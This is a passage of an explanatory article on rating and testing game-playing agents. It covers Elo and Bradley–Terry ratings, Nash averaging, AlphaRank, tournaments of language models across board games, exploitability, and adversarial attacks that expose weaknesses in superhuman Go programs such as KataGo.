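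P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An agent with strength 3 should therefore win three quarters of its games against an agent with strength 1. The Elo scale, familiar from chess, expresses the same model in logarithms. An agent's rating is *R* = 400 × log₁₀ γ, so the prediction depends only on the difference between two ratings:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ)/400))

Solving for the difference turns a win rate *p* into a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

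| Win rate | Rating gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 382 |
| 99% | 798 |

The uncertainty in the win rate carries over to the Elo gap. An agent that wins 55 of 100 games has an estimated lead of 35 points, but the 95% interval runs from 33 points behind to 106 points ahead.

A win rate of 0% or 100% would give an infinite rating gap, so rating software usually adds a small penalty for extreme values. In the ten-game arena of Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Plus finished last in all 12 of its matches of Century, a trading game, and was rated 591, while the next-lowest rating was 1105. The penalty mostly determines the size of that gap.

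Software fits the model by finding the strengths that make the observed results most likely. At the best fit, each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair plays equally often, the ratings therefore rank the agents in the same order as their total wins. The model is more useful when schedules differ, because an agent that wins half its games against strong opponents can get a higher rating than one that wins 80% against weak ones.

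Chess federations and many game sites update ratings after each game instead. They add *K* × (result − predicted result) to the old rating, where *K* is a constant such as 32. A player who beats someone rated 200 points higher had a predicted result of 0.24 and gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points. Updating after each game lets a rating follow a person whose skill changes, but it makes the rating depend on the order of the games. A finished program does not change, so testers can estimate its rating from all its games at once.

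Only differences between ratings matter, and testers choose the zero point arbitrarily, so a rating of 1500 in one pool of agents can't be compared with a rating of 1500 in another.

A tester can also check the model's predictions. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A is 191 points above B and 382 above C, so A should beat C 90% of the time, but in some pools C beats A.

### A circle, and a copy

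Suppose one player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. If they play each other equally often, each wins half its games, so all three get the same rating. The ratings then predict an even contest between any two of them, although the same one always wins.

Now add a second copy of Rock, which draws with the first. No player has changed how it plays, but Paper now has two opponents it always beats. These are the scores over one game per pair, with ratings set to average zero:

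| Player | Score without the copy | Rating | Score with the copy | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Second Rock | – | – | 50% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 0 | 67% | +92 |
| Scissors | 50% | 0 | 33% | −92 |

Paper now has the highest rating and Scissors the lowest, so Paper's predicted win rate against Scissors is 74%, even though Scissors always beats Paper.

Near-copies are common in real tests. A developer may enter ten saved versions of one trained agent. Zhang and colleagues entered three of their nine models in two harnesses each. An agent that happens to do well against the duplicated entry moves up the ranking.

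### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a remedy called Nash averaging in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). It is based on a game in which two people each secretly pick an agent from the pool. The two agents play, and the person whose agent wins collects a point from the other. The equilibrium of this game is a mixture of agents that no agent in the pool can beat on average. Nash averaging rates each agent by its expected result against that mixture.

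For Rock, Paper and Scissors, the equilibrium mixture is a third of each. Each player wins a third of its games against this mixture, loses a third and draws a third, so all three rate zero. After a copy of Rock is added, several mixtures are equilibria, and the method uses the most evenly spread one. The two Rocks get a sixth each and the others keep their thirds, so all four players still rate zero, and in general adding copies of a player doesn't change the ratings.

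Weak opponents have no effect either. If a hundred novices that lose to everyone join the pool, the equilibrium gives them zero weight, so an agent can't improve its rating by beating them more thoroughly than its rivals do.

Nash averaging gives every agent inside the equilibrium a rating of zero, so it does not rank them against each other. That is reasonable for Rock, Paper and Scissors but unhelpful to a developer who has to choose one agent.

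A ranking based on the equilibrium can also depend heavily on one close match. Suppose A wins 51% of its games against B, and both beat C and D. A then beats everyone, so the equilibrium consists of A alone, and the other agents are ranked only by their results against A. If C wins 40% against A and D wins 30%, C ranks above D. If B instead wins 51% against A, the equilibrium consists of B alone. If C then wins 10% against B and D wins 30%, D ranks above C. Most tests include too few games to tell 51% from 50%, so luck would decide the order of C and D.

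The method also relies on one side's gain being the other's loss. Games with more than two players, or where both sides can gain, may have many equilibria that give different ratings. Like any rating, it covers only the agents in the pool, so it cannot measure exploitability, which is how much a purpose-built opponent could gain.

### AlphaRank

Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced AlphaRank in 2019 partly to handle games with more than two players. The method imagines a population of *m* members who all use the same agent. One member switches to another agent, chosen at random, and the newcomer either spreads through the whole population or dies out. It takes over with probability

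(1 − e^(−α*d*)) / (1 − e^(−α*md*))

where *d* is the newcomer's advantage, such as its win rate minus the current agent's win rate when the two meet. If *d* is zero, the probability is 1/*m*. Repeating this gives an endless sequence of takeovers, and AlphaRank scores each agent by the share of time the population spends using it.

The constant α sets how strongly win rates affect a newcomer's chance of taking over the population. In a population of 50 with α = 10, a newcomer that wins 70% of its games takes over more than 98% of the time, and one that wins 51% takes over more than 18% of the time. With α = 1,000, both take over almost every time, so a 51% win rate counts as much as a 70% one. Users normally raise α until the ranking stops changing, which makes the ranking depend only on who beats whom. If luck reverses the result of a close match, the ranking can change too.

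With a large α, the population cycles from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back, and spends a third of its time on each, so AlphaRank represents the circle correctly. But adding a second Rock still changes the ranking. When everyone uses Scissors, a random newcomer is now twice as likely to be a Rock, so the population leaves Scissors twice as fast. It then spends 40% of its time on Paper and 20% on each of the two Rocks and Scissors, which puts Paper first again.

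For games with several seats, AlphaRank tracks complete line-ups instead of single agents and changes one seat at a time. This keeps information that pairwise results lose, but the number of line-ups grows quickly. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, 16 algorithms could fill a four-player table in 65,536 ways. The study used AlphaRank because results can be circular and its games have different scoring scales. It also used Soft Condorcet Optimization, which searches for the ratings that contradict as few of the observed orderings as possible.

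### Fifty agents playing Exploding Kittens

It takes many games to measure how often real agents beat each other in cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents for two-player Exploding Kittens with five recipes. In most of them, the agent first copied the play of several earlier agents, then played 1.25 million games against a pool of fixed opponents and saved versions of itself.

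The ten best saved versions from each recipe entered a tournament in which every pair played 500 games, with each agent moving first in half of them. Ananda Kumar ranked the 50 agents in two ways. A Bradley–Terry rating follows the total number of games won. A match record treats the 500 games between two agents as one match and counts how many opponents each agent beat. These two agents came out on top:

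| | Final version, baseline recipe | Mid-training version, recipe that copied a single algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Rank by games won | 1 | 2 |
| Opponents beaten, out of 49 | 38 | 47 |
| Rank by opponents beaten | 8 | 1 |
| Win rate against hardest opponent | 37% | 49% |
| Win rate against easiest opponent | 76% | 70% |

The baseline agent won more games by beating weaker agents heavily, while the other agent beat almost everyone by smaller margins. The top 20 agents then played each other again, with 2,000 games per pair. The baseline agent came second by games won and ninth by opponents beaten. It won eight matches, taking 64.6% of the games on average, and lost eleven, taking 46.1% on average. Which agent is better depends on whether the user expects a mixture of opponents or one particular strong rival.

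In 15% of the trios among the top 20 of the 50-agent tournament, the agents beat each other in a circle (A beat B, B beat C and C beat A). That figure alone is weak evidence that the circles are real, because three matches between equal players have eight possible outcomes and two of them are circles, so luck would produce 25%. Stronger evidence is that in 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won by more than the margin of error. If the higher-rated agent were always at least as good, luck should produce no more than about five such upsets, so some of the circles are real.

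One agent won all 19 of its matches in the top-20 playoff, with an average of 54.5% of games won per match, so Nash averaging would give it all the weight. The other 19 agents' ratings would then depend only on their results against it.

### Strong against strangers, weak against peers

Two of the recipes differed in a single setting. In the baseline, a matchmaking rule favoured opponents that the agent beat about half the time. In the other version, at least 40% of opponent choices came only from the fixed part of the pool, which contained earlier agents, a rule-based bot and a random player. Ananda Kumar tested both against those two simple players and against two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B:

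| | Baseline recipe | Baseline with more fixed opponents | Recipe that copied a single algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the playoff | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Language models' win rate against them | 14.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Win rate against random | 89.7% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| Win rate against the rule-based bot | 95.4% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| Average place among the 20 trained agents | 14.0 | 17.7 | 5.4 |

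The agents that faced more fixed opponents did best against all four test opponents but finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff. Across all 20 agents, an agent's rank among trained agents was almost unrelated to its rank against the language models (correlation of −0.12).

Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent trained mostly against its own saved versions learns to beat players similar to itself, while training against fixed opponents teaches it to handle unfamiliar play. The results fit this explanation, but the random player and the rule-based bot were in the training pool, so extra practice against them could also account for the better scores. Only the language models were new to the agents, and they were weak. Qwen3-30B won exactly half its games against the random player. The training may therefore have taught the agents to exploit weak play, and they were not tested against a strong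 opponent from outside the training pool.

The playoff also drew nine of its 20 agents from one recipe, so an agent with a poor match-up against that recipe lost up to nine times for the same reason. Ananda Kumar trained each recipe from only one random seed, so another training run could change the order of the recipes. He recommends reporting a rating, a match record and results against outside opponents, and saying which of the three supports any headline claim.

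### One ranking for ten games

Ratings let a tester combine games whose scores can't be compared directly, such as chips in poker and boxes in Dots and Boxes. Plomecka and colleagues do this in the Google DeepMind and Kaggle arena, where 39 language models had played 147,015 games by November 2026. They reduce each game to a win, draw or loss and fit one Bradley–Terry model to all the results.

The arena had recorded 29,932 poker matches but only 8,838 chess games, so an unweighted fit would give poker more than three times as much influence as chess. Plomecka and colleagues therefore weight each result by one divided by the number of results in its game, which gives every game the same total weight.

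They save money by scheduling games adaptively, since playing the maximum number for every pair would have cost about $3.8 million. Every few minutes, the scheduler fits a separate rating model to each game and estimates the confidence level for which model in a pair is stronger. Up to 95% confidence, the pair keeps its full target, normally 20 games in each seat order. Above that, the target shrinks by the cube of the fraction of the way from 95% to 100%. At 98% confidence, three fifths of the way, it shrinks by 0.6³ = 21.6%, leaving 15 games in each seat order after rounding down. At 99%, nine remain.

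The scheduler used 61.7% fewer games than the maximum, and the games cost about $1.4 million. Pairs of models within 40 rating points of each other played 96% of their allowed games, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 16%. The savings are slightly overstated because the scheduler counted each result in the two team games four times, which made its estimates seem more certain than they were.

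To check the method, Plomecka and colleagues replayed the earlier 18-model chess tournament. The scheduler needed 1,462 of the 6,120 games, ordered 98.9% of the model pairs the same way as the full tournament, and found the same top five in all 200 replays. It reversed first and second place in 77.5% of the replays, but those two models were almost level in the full tournament.

Gemini 4 Carbon led the November ranking with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. Carbon's 63-point lead over Argon corresponds to an expected score of about 59% in a game chosen uniformly at random from the ten. None of the three had played poker, because the arena had not updated its poker data since early October.

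### What the combined rating averages away

Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking assumes one strength per model across all games. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show how far from the truth this can be. In the arena's first release they rated 247 and 243, which predicts an almost even contest. These were the results of their games against each other:

| Game | Opus 5 wins | Draws | GPT-5.6 Sol wins |
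|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| All games | 170 | 39 | 169 |

The total is as even as the ratings predict, but the two models are far apart in most individual games. Across the arena, pairs of models differ on average by 235 points within a game and by 92 points on the combined scale. A typical favourite should therefore win about 79% of the time within a game, compared with 63% based on the combined ratings.

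A single rating cannot fit ten different gaps, so it also depends on the schedule. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and adding it back under the adaptive scheduler. The three top models ended 61 to 71 points below their full ratings. The scheduler had stopped lopsided matches after two games, which gave close matches more weight and pulled the ratings towards the middle.

The copy problem also arises with games when each game has equal weight. Five of the ten are two-player board games with nothing hidden, so they supply half the weight, and adding another game like chess would favour models that plan well. When the researchers gave each category of game equal weight instead, GPT-5.5 overtook GPT-6 Astra for fourth place and 30 of the 741 pairs of models changed order. The broad ranking was stable, with the same four models leading under six of the seven methods the researchers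 tried for combining the games, and also when they left out any one game.

A model's rating can change even when the model stays the same. GPT-5.5 fell from 311 to 284 points as 16 new models joined and eight older ones re-entered with a better harness. Among the 15 unchanged models, only two of 105 pairs swapped order. The eight models with the updated harness gained 21 to 101 points. The largest gain, by Claude Opus 4.6, was bigger than the gap between first and second place.

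### Ten Eurogames at three-player tables

DECE, Zhang and colleagues' arena of German-style strategy games (Eurogames), tested 12 pairings of model and harness. Each pairing played 12 three-player matches of every game, four from each seat. An agent's placement score is the share of opponents it finishes ahead of, with a tie counted as half. In a three-player match, first place scores 100%, second 50% and last 0%.

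Twelve matches give a rough estimate of a player's score in one game. If an average player finishes first, second and last equally often, its score has a 95% margin of error of about 23 points after 12 matches and 7 points after 120, so the ten-game averages are much more reliable than the results for one game. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 75.6% in the OpenCode harness and 75.4% in Codex, a difference too small to separate the two harnesses.

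To see whether skill in some games predicts skill in another, Zhang and colleagues compared the pairings' ranking on nine games with their ranking on the tenth. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way, 0 when they agree on half the pairs, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On average, τ was 0.664, and the nine-game ranking put 83.9% of pairs in the right order. Agreement was highest when Carcassonne was the tenth game (0.86) and lowest when Splendor was (0.49).

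Splendor may not require unusual skills, though. When the researchers randomly split each game's 48 matches into halves, the agreement between the two rankings averaged only 0.47 across games and was 0.18 for Splendor. Since rankings varied this much within the same game, much of the disagreement between games is probably luck. Each half has only half as many matches, which lowers the agreement, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for agreement between games.

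Some differences between games are too large to be due to luck. Qwen3.8-Max in its maker's harness, Qwen Code, scored 91.7% in Carcassonne (interval 79% to 100%) and 37.5% in Ark Nova (18% to 60%).

### Harnesses and table sizes

Qwen3.8-Max did better on average in Qwen Code than in OpenCode, but the two versions did not always face the same opponents. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with the same seeds, seats and opposing agents. In Splendor, the model scored 33.3% in OpenCode and 91.7% in Qwen Code, and did better in Qwen Code in all six matched scenarios. In 7 Wonders, it scored 75.0% in OpenCode and 83.3% in Qwen Code, a difference small enough to be luck. In Splendor, the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash scored only 8 points higher in Qwen Code than in OpenCode.

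Six wins or six losses out of six would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Correcting for the four comparisons in the experiment raises that to 12.5%. The effect in Splendor is large, but the test is too small to show that Qwen Code generally suits this model.

Another 252 matches in three of the games had two or four players. In Splendor, the two-player ranking was almost unrelated to the three-player ranking, with a correlation of 0.07. The same correlation was 0.70 in Brass: Birmingham. Qwen3.8-Max in Qwen Code scored 41.7%, 70.8% and 80.6% in Splendor with two, three and four players. In Brass, DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 29.2% with two players and 75.0% with four.

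Table size may matter here, but the three-player Splendor ranking was barely self-consistent, so luck alone could produce a correlation near zero. The opponents also changed with the table size. The evidence supports keeping results for different table sizes separate, but it is too weak to show which models benefit from a larger table.

### A search player among language models

Zhang and colleagues also tested a player using information-set MCTS, which builds one search tree for all possible deals. It ran at most 1,024 simulations per decision, with a target of 30 seconds, and used handwritten scores to guide its simulated moves. It played six matches of each game, always against two language-model agents, and averaged 44.6%.

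| Game | Placement score | Opponents beaten, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Brass: Birmingham | 83.3% | 10 |
| Azul | 75.0% | 9 |
| Harmonies | 70.8% | 8½ |
| Splendor | 66.7% | 8 |
| Century | 66.7% | 8 |
| The Castles of Burgundy | 41.7% | 5 |
| Carcassonne | 16.7% | 2 |
| 7 Wonders | 16.7% | 2 |
| Ark Nova | 8.3% | 1 |
| Wingspan | 0% | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores. If the 12 comparisons in each game were independent, the 95% interval would be about 55% to 95% for Brass and 0% to 24% for Wingspan. The true intervals are somewhat wider, because one good or bad match affects two comparisons. The search player was clearly better at Brass than at Wingspan, but the order of the games in between is uncertain.

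Game length does not explain the pattern. Wingspan and Ark Nova are among the longest games in the set, but so is Brass, and 7 Wonders is the shortest. The quality of each game's handwritten scores could matter more, though the researchers did not test this.

The overall average has a margin of roughly 10 points, so the search player is level with about four of the 12 language-model pairings. This average doesn't describe the search player's results in any of its games well. A developer would find the search player a strong opponent in Azul but a useless one in Wingspan.

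### What pairs leave out at larger tables

Both the placement score and the Bradley–Terry model break a three-player match into three two-player results. Zhang and colleagues give each result half weight in their ratings so that one match does not count as three.

Averaging placements, with 100% for first, 50% for second and 0% for last, hides how often an agent wins. In one experiment, DeepSeek's V4-Flash model scored 58.3% over 18 matches in each of two harnesses, with seven firsts, seven seconds and four lasts in one, and six, nine and three in the other. An agent that always comes second scores 50% and never wins, while one that alternates between first and last also scores 50% but wins half its matches. If only winning counts, the second agent is far better, and the score gives no credit to an agent that rightly takes risks to win.

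The three results from one match are also linked. If Ann finishes ahead of Ben and Ben ahead of Cleo, Ann must have finished ahead of Cleo. The 480 matches therefore contain 1,440 pairwise results but much less information than 1,440 separate games. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole matches when they calculate intervals. Treating the pairs as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

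Pairwise results also don't account for the third player's influence. Suppose Ann finishes ahead of Ben 70% of the time when Cleo is the third player, because Cleo tends to attack Ben, and 40% of the time when Dan is. If Cleo and Dan play equally often, Ann finishes ahead of Ben in 55% of matches. If Cleo plays nine matches in ten, the figure is 67%. Neither figure measures Ann's strength against Ben alone, but a rating computed from either one would use it as if it did.

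Recording results for every complete line-up, as AlphaRank does, would keep this information. But 12 agents can form 220 trios, and DECE has only 48 matches per game, so most trios never met. With so few matches, testers have little choice but to combine pairwise results. They can still publish every finishing order with all three players' names, so that others can check whether the third player affected the result.

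## Weaknesses that a high win rate can hide

A rating describes how an agent does against the opponents in its pool. If the agent scores at least 50% against each of them, it will also score at least 50% against an opponent who copies one of them at random each game, because that score is an average of its scores against the pool. But a new opponent may play in ways that no member of the pool does, and playing more games within the pool doesn't limit how badly the agent could do against that opponent.

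### Best responses and exploitability

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player slightly favours rock. It plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. These are the results of three simple opponents against it:

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
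| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

Always playing paper is the best response, meaning the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. Mixing the three moves can't do better, because it earns an average of the three rows.

Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy, compared with what it could gain against optimal play. For a strategy σ in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss,

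exploitability(σ) = max over τ of *u*(τ, σ) − *v*

Here *u*(τ, σ) is the average result of an opponent that plays strategy τ against σ, and *v* is the most that an opponent can expect against optimal play. If the players alternate seats, *v* is 0. The player that favours rock therefore has an exploitability of 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. If a draw counts as half a win, an opponent that always plays paper scores 55% against it. A player that chooses each move at random with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

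The player that favours rock scores 50% against an opponent that always plays rock, 55% against one that always plays scissors and 50% against one that moves at random. In a pool of these three, no opponent beats it, so the results don't reveal its weakness to paper. The gap between win rate and exploitability can be much wider. A player that always plays rock would win every game in a pool of scissors players, yet its exploitability is 1, the highest possible.

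A best response to one opponent is often a poor strategy against others. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays paper beats an opponent who favors rock but loses every game to one who always plays scissors.

### Why exact values need small games

To calculate a best response exactly, the tester fixes the agent's strategy and works backwards from the end of the game, choosing the responder's best move at each point. When cards are hidden, the responder has to make the same move in all the states it cannot tell apart, which together form an information set. The tester therefore weights each state by how likely the agent was to reach it and picks the move with the best weighted average. The calculation covers every position the responder could bring about and needs the agent's move probabilities in each one.

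This is practical in Leduc hold'em, which uses a six-card deck. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that it is impractical in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible states. For a search agent, the tester would also have to run a full search in each position.

Testing an agent against an optimal opponent can miss its weaknesses. When Kelidari and colleagues tested a simple self-play agent in Leduc hold'em, it came close to matching a nearly optimal player. A best response to the agent would do at least as well as that player did, and could do far better. An optimal player protects itself against losing but doesn't try to punish mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always plays rock still breaks even on average against an optimal opponent.

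### Attacking an agent to find a lower bound

In larger games, testers look for any opponent that beats the agent. That opponent's winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because the best response wins at least as much.

In 2017, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling published a method of this kind for poker, called local best response. The attacker has access to the agent's strategy, so it can calculate how likely the agent is to hold each hand and how the agent would react to a bet. It then compares a few options, assuming that nobody bets afterwards.

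Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the attacker has a weak hand. If both players check to the end, the attacker wins 25% of the time, which is worth 2.5 chips on average. If the attacker bets 10 chips instead, the agent would fold 60% of the hands it might hold, and the attacker would beat the rest only 10% of the time. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10) = 3.2 chips, so the attacker bluffs and profits because the agent folds too often. A true best response would also plan its later bets and might win more.

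Local best response relies on poker knowledge, but training an adversary takes very little knowledge of the game. The tester freezes the agent and trains a second agent solely to beat it. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Dustin Rubin tested two agents this way in the digital card game Legends of Code and Magic. One was ByteRL, the 2022 competition champion, which plays from a trained network without search. The other was Rubin's own search agent, which scored 50.5% against ByteRL. After 250 rounds of training on a fixed set of 32 decks, the attacker won 90.1% of its games against ByteRL and 61.9% against the search agent.

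The two agents looked equal in their head-to-head games, but those games aren't fully comparable with the games under attack. In the head-to-head games, the search agent had to guess its opponent's deck and sampled 64 possible deals per decision. Under attack, it knew the deck list and sampled 16. A version that sampled 64 deals under attack lost 69.3% of its games.

An attack gives only a lower bound on an agent's weakness. If the attacker wins 62% of games, a better attacker might win more, and if it fails, a different attack might still succeed. Attacks that use tree search also need a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less compute and searches for situations that an agent handles badly without training an adversary.

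In games with three or more players, low exploitability no longer protects a player. Researchers can still add up how much each player would gain by changing strategy alone, but a total of zero means only that the players are in equilibrium. In the earlier kingmaking example, equilibrium did not protect Ann from Cleo. A trained attacker's winnings are also harder to interpret, because some of them may come from a third player rather than the agent under test.

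### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned through self-play and chooses moves with MCTS guided by a neural network. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, given that it was far stronger than any human and self-play should already have exposed its easy weaknesses.

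Wang and colleagues' adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Ordinary MCTS would have used the adversary's network to predict KataGo's replies, so they changed the search to use KataGo's network instead. They trained the adversary first against early, weak versions of KataGo, moved to stronger ones as it began to win, and then let KataGo search more.

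The earliest successful adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation that KataGo had used. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones cannot survive. The adversary scattered such stones in KataGo's areas, waited for KataGo to pass, and then passed too, ending the game while it was ahead on points. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

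A later adversary, trained against the repaired program with about 14% of KataGo's training computation, led KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

The adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits (search iterations) per move. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, that last result means the original KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946 out of 1. More search helped only a little. The adversary won 72% of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

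The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet amateurs easily beat the adversary. These results form a circle, which a single rating per player cannot represent. If the adversary had simply learned to play better Go, it would have beaten the amateurs too.

Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against either program. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. Others have since used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

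#### Defences since 2022

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting some self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the old adversary lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that network when the network used 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer KataGo networks and built two defences of their own. One alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that such a network might misjudge large rings. A transformer can relate any two points on the board directly, so the team trained a strong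 Go program with one. They trained new attackers against each defence:

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on two newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
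| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later work by the research group FAR.AI. The May 2024 network had more defensive training than its predecessor but lost about twice as often at the same search budget. It faced a different attacker, so a lower attacker win rate in this table can mean a better defence or a weaker attack.

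Each defence worked against the attacks used in its training. After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the earlier adversaries but lost to new ones that varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it, though to a person these variations hardly differ. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating positions. That attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it did worse as KataGo searched more.

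The defences did increase the computation needed to find attacks. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore treat the computation an attacker needs as one measure of an agent's robustness. This measure is more informative than whether an attack exists.

KataGo's developers began using transformers for self-play in August 2026. The new networks' ratings on the KataGo training site are based only on games between KataGo networks, which may inflate the ratings slightly, according to the site. The site has no results against ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost 78% of its games to a ring attack, so switching to transformers is unlikely to have fixed the problem by itself.

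### Matches against human experts

People had used KataGo as an opponent and an analysis tool since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found the ring attack before 2022. Even extensive ordinary play against people can therefore miss a serious weakness. In a 2026 match, Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap and extra time, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). Pelrine had beaten an older KataGo bot after giving it nine stones.

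AI took longer to beat top human players at Stratego, where each side has 40 hidden pieces, than at Go. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which learned through self-play and searches before each move. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost one and drew four.

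DeepMind's earlier program, DeepNash, had a similar win rate in 2022, but the two tests were very different:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Players on the website Gravon | Pim Niemeijer |
| Games | 50 | 20 |
| Score | 84% | 85%, with draws as half a win |
| Opponent knew it was a program | No | Yes |
| Opponent knew it would not adapt | No | Yes |
| Setting | Single online matches | Three weeks, with time to prepare |

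Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left Gravon by 2022, and that DeepNash's opponents there had no reason to look for weaknesses in a program. Niemeijer did have a reason, because he received $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, in addition to $1,000 for taking part, and he knew that a trick that worked once would probably work again. Sokota and colleagues are a rival team, but later results support their account. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

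*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the paper on DeepNash, reports that its training method converged to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The losses in 2023 don't disprove that, because even an optimal player loses many individual games of Stratego when bluffs fail or guesses are wrong. Stratego is also far too large for anyone to calculate DeepNash's exploitability, so a handful of losses can't show whether the claim is true.

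#### What twenty games can show

Niemeijer and Ataraxos played 16 games that didn't end in a draw. If the two were equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of the 16 with probability 17/65,536, or 0.026%. Sokota and colleagues give this figure and add that the games weren't really independent, because Niemeijer changed his approach as he learned. Still, luck can't plausibly explain the result. The 95% interval around the 85% score is roughly 73% to 97%, so the match shows that Ataraxos was much better than Niemeijer under these conditions, but not exactly how much better.

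Twenty games against one expert give less evidence about how Ataraxos would do against other opponents. It also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship, who played in a wider range of styles. It won 97% to 99% of its games against five older Stratego bots, a result that Sokota and colleagues consider useful only as a sanity check.

In Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces per player, the team played longer series against three of the top four players. Without search, their program beat two of them clearly but led the third, Niemeijer, by only 26 wins to 21, with three draws. Against an equally strong player, it would lead by at least that much more than a quarter of the time, so those 50 games alone could not show that it was better than him. With search, it beat him 31–14 with five draws, even though he had learned about its style in the previous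 50 games.

Some other tests include many more games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that their agent beat the two strongest human players of an online strategy game 189–67 and 32–18. It also led the public ranking for ten weeks, which exposed it to many styles of play.

None of these matches tested an agent as thoroughly as a trained adversary would. Niemeijer played 20 games, while the adversary that beat KataGo trained for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on one graphics card. Niemeijer found no reliable trick, which is good evidence that Ataraxos has no weakness obvious to an expert, but it is still unknown whether it has one like KataGo's. The team has published its code, so other researchers could train an adversary to find out. Records of all 20 games are on the Ataraxos website.

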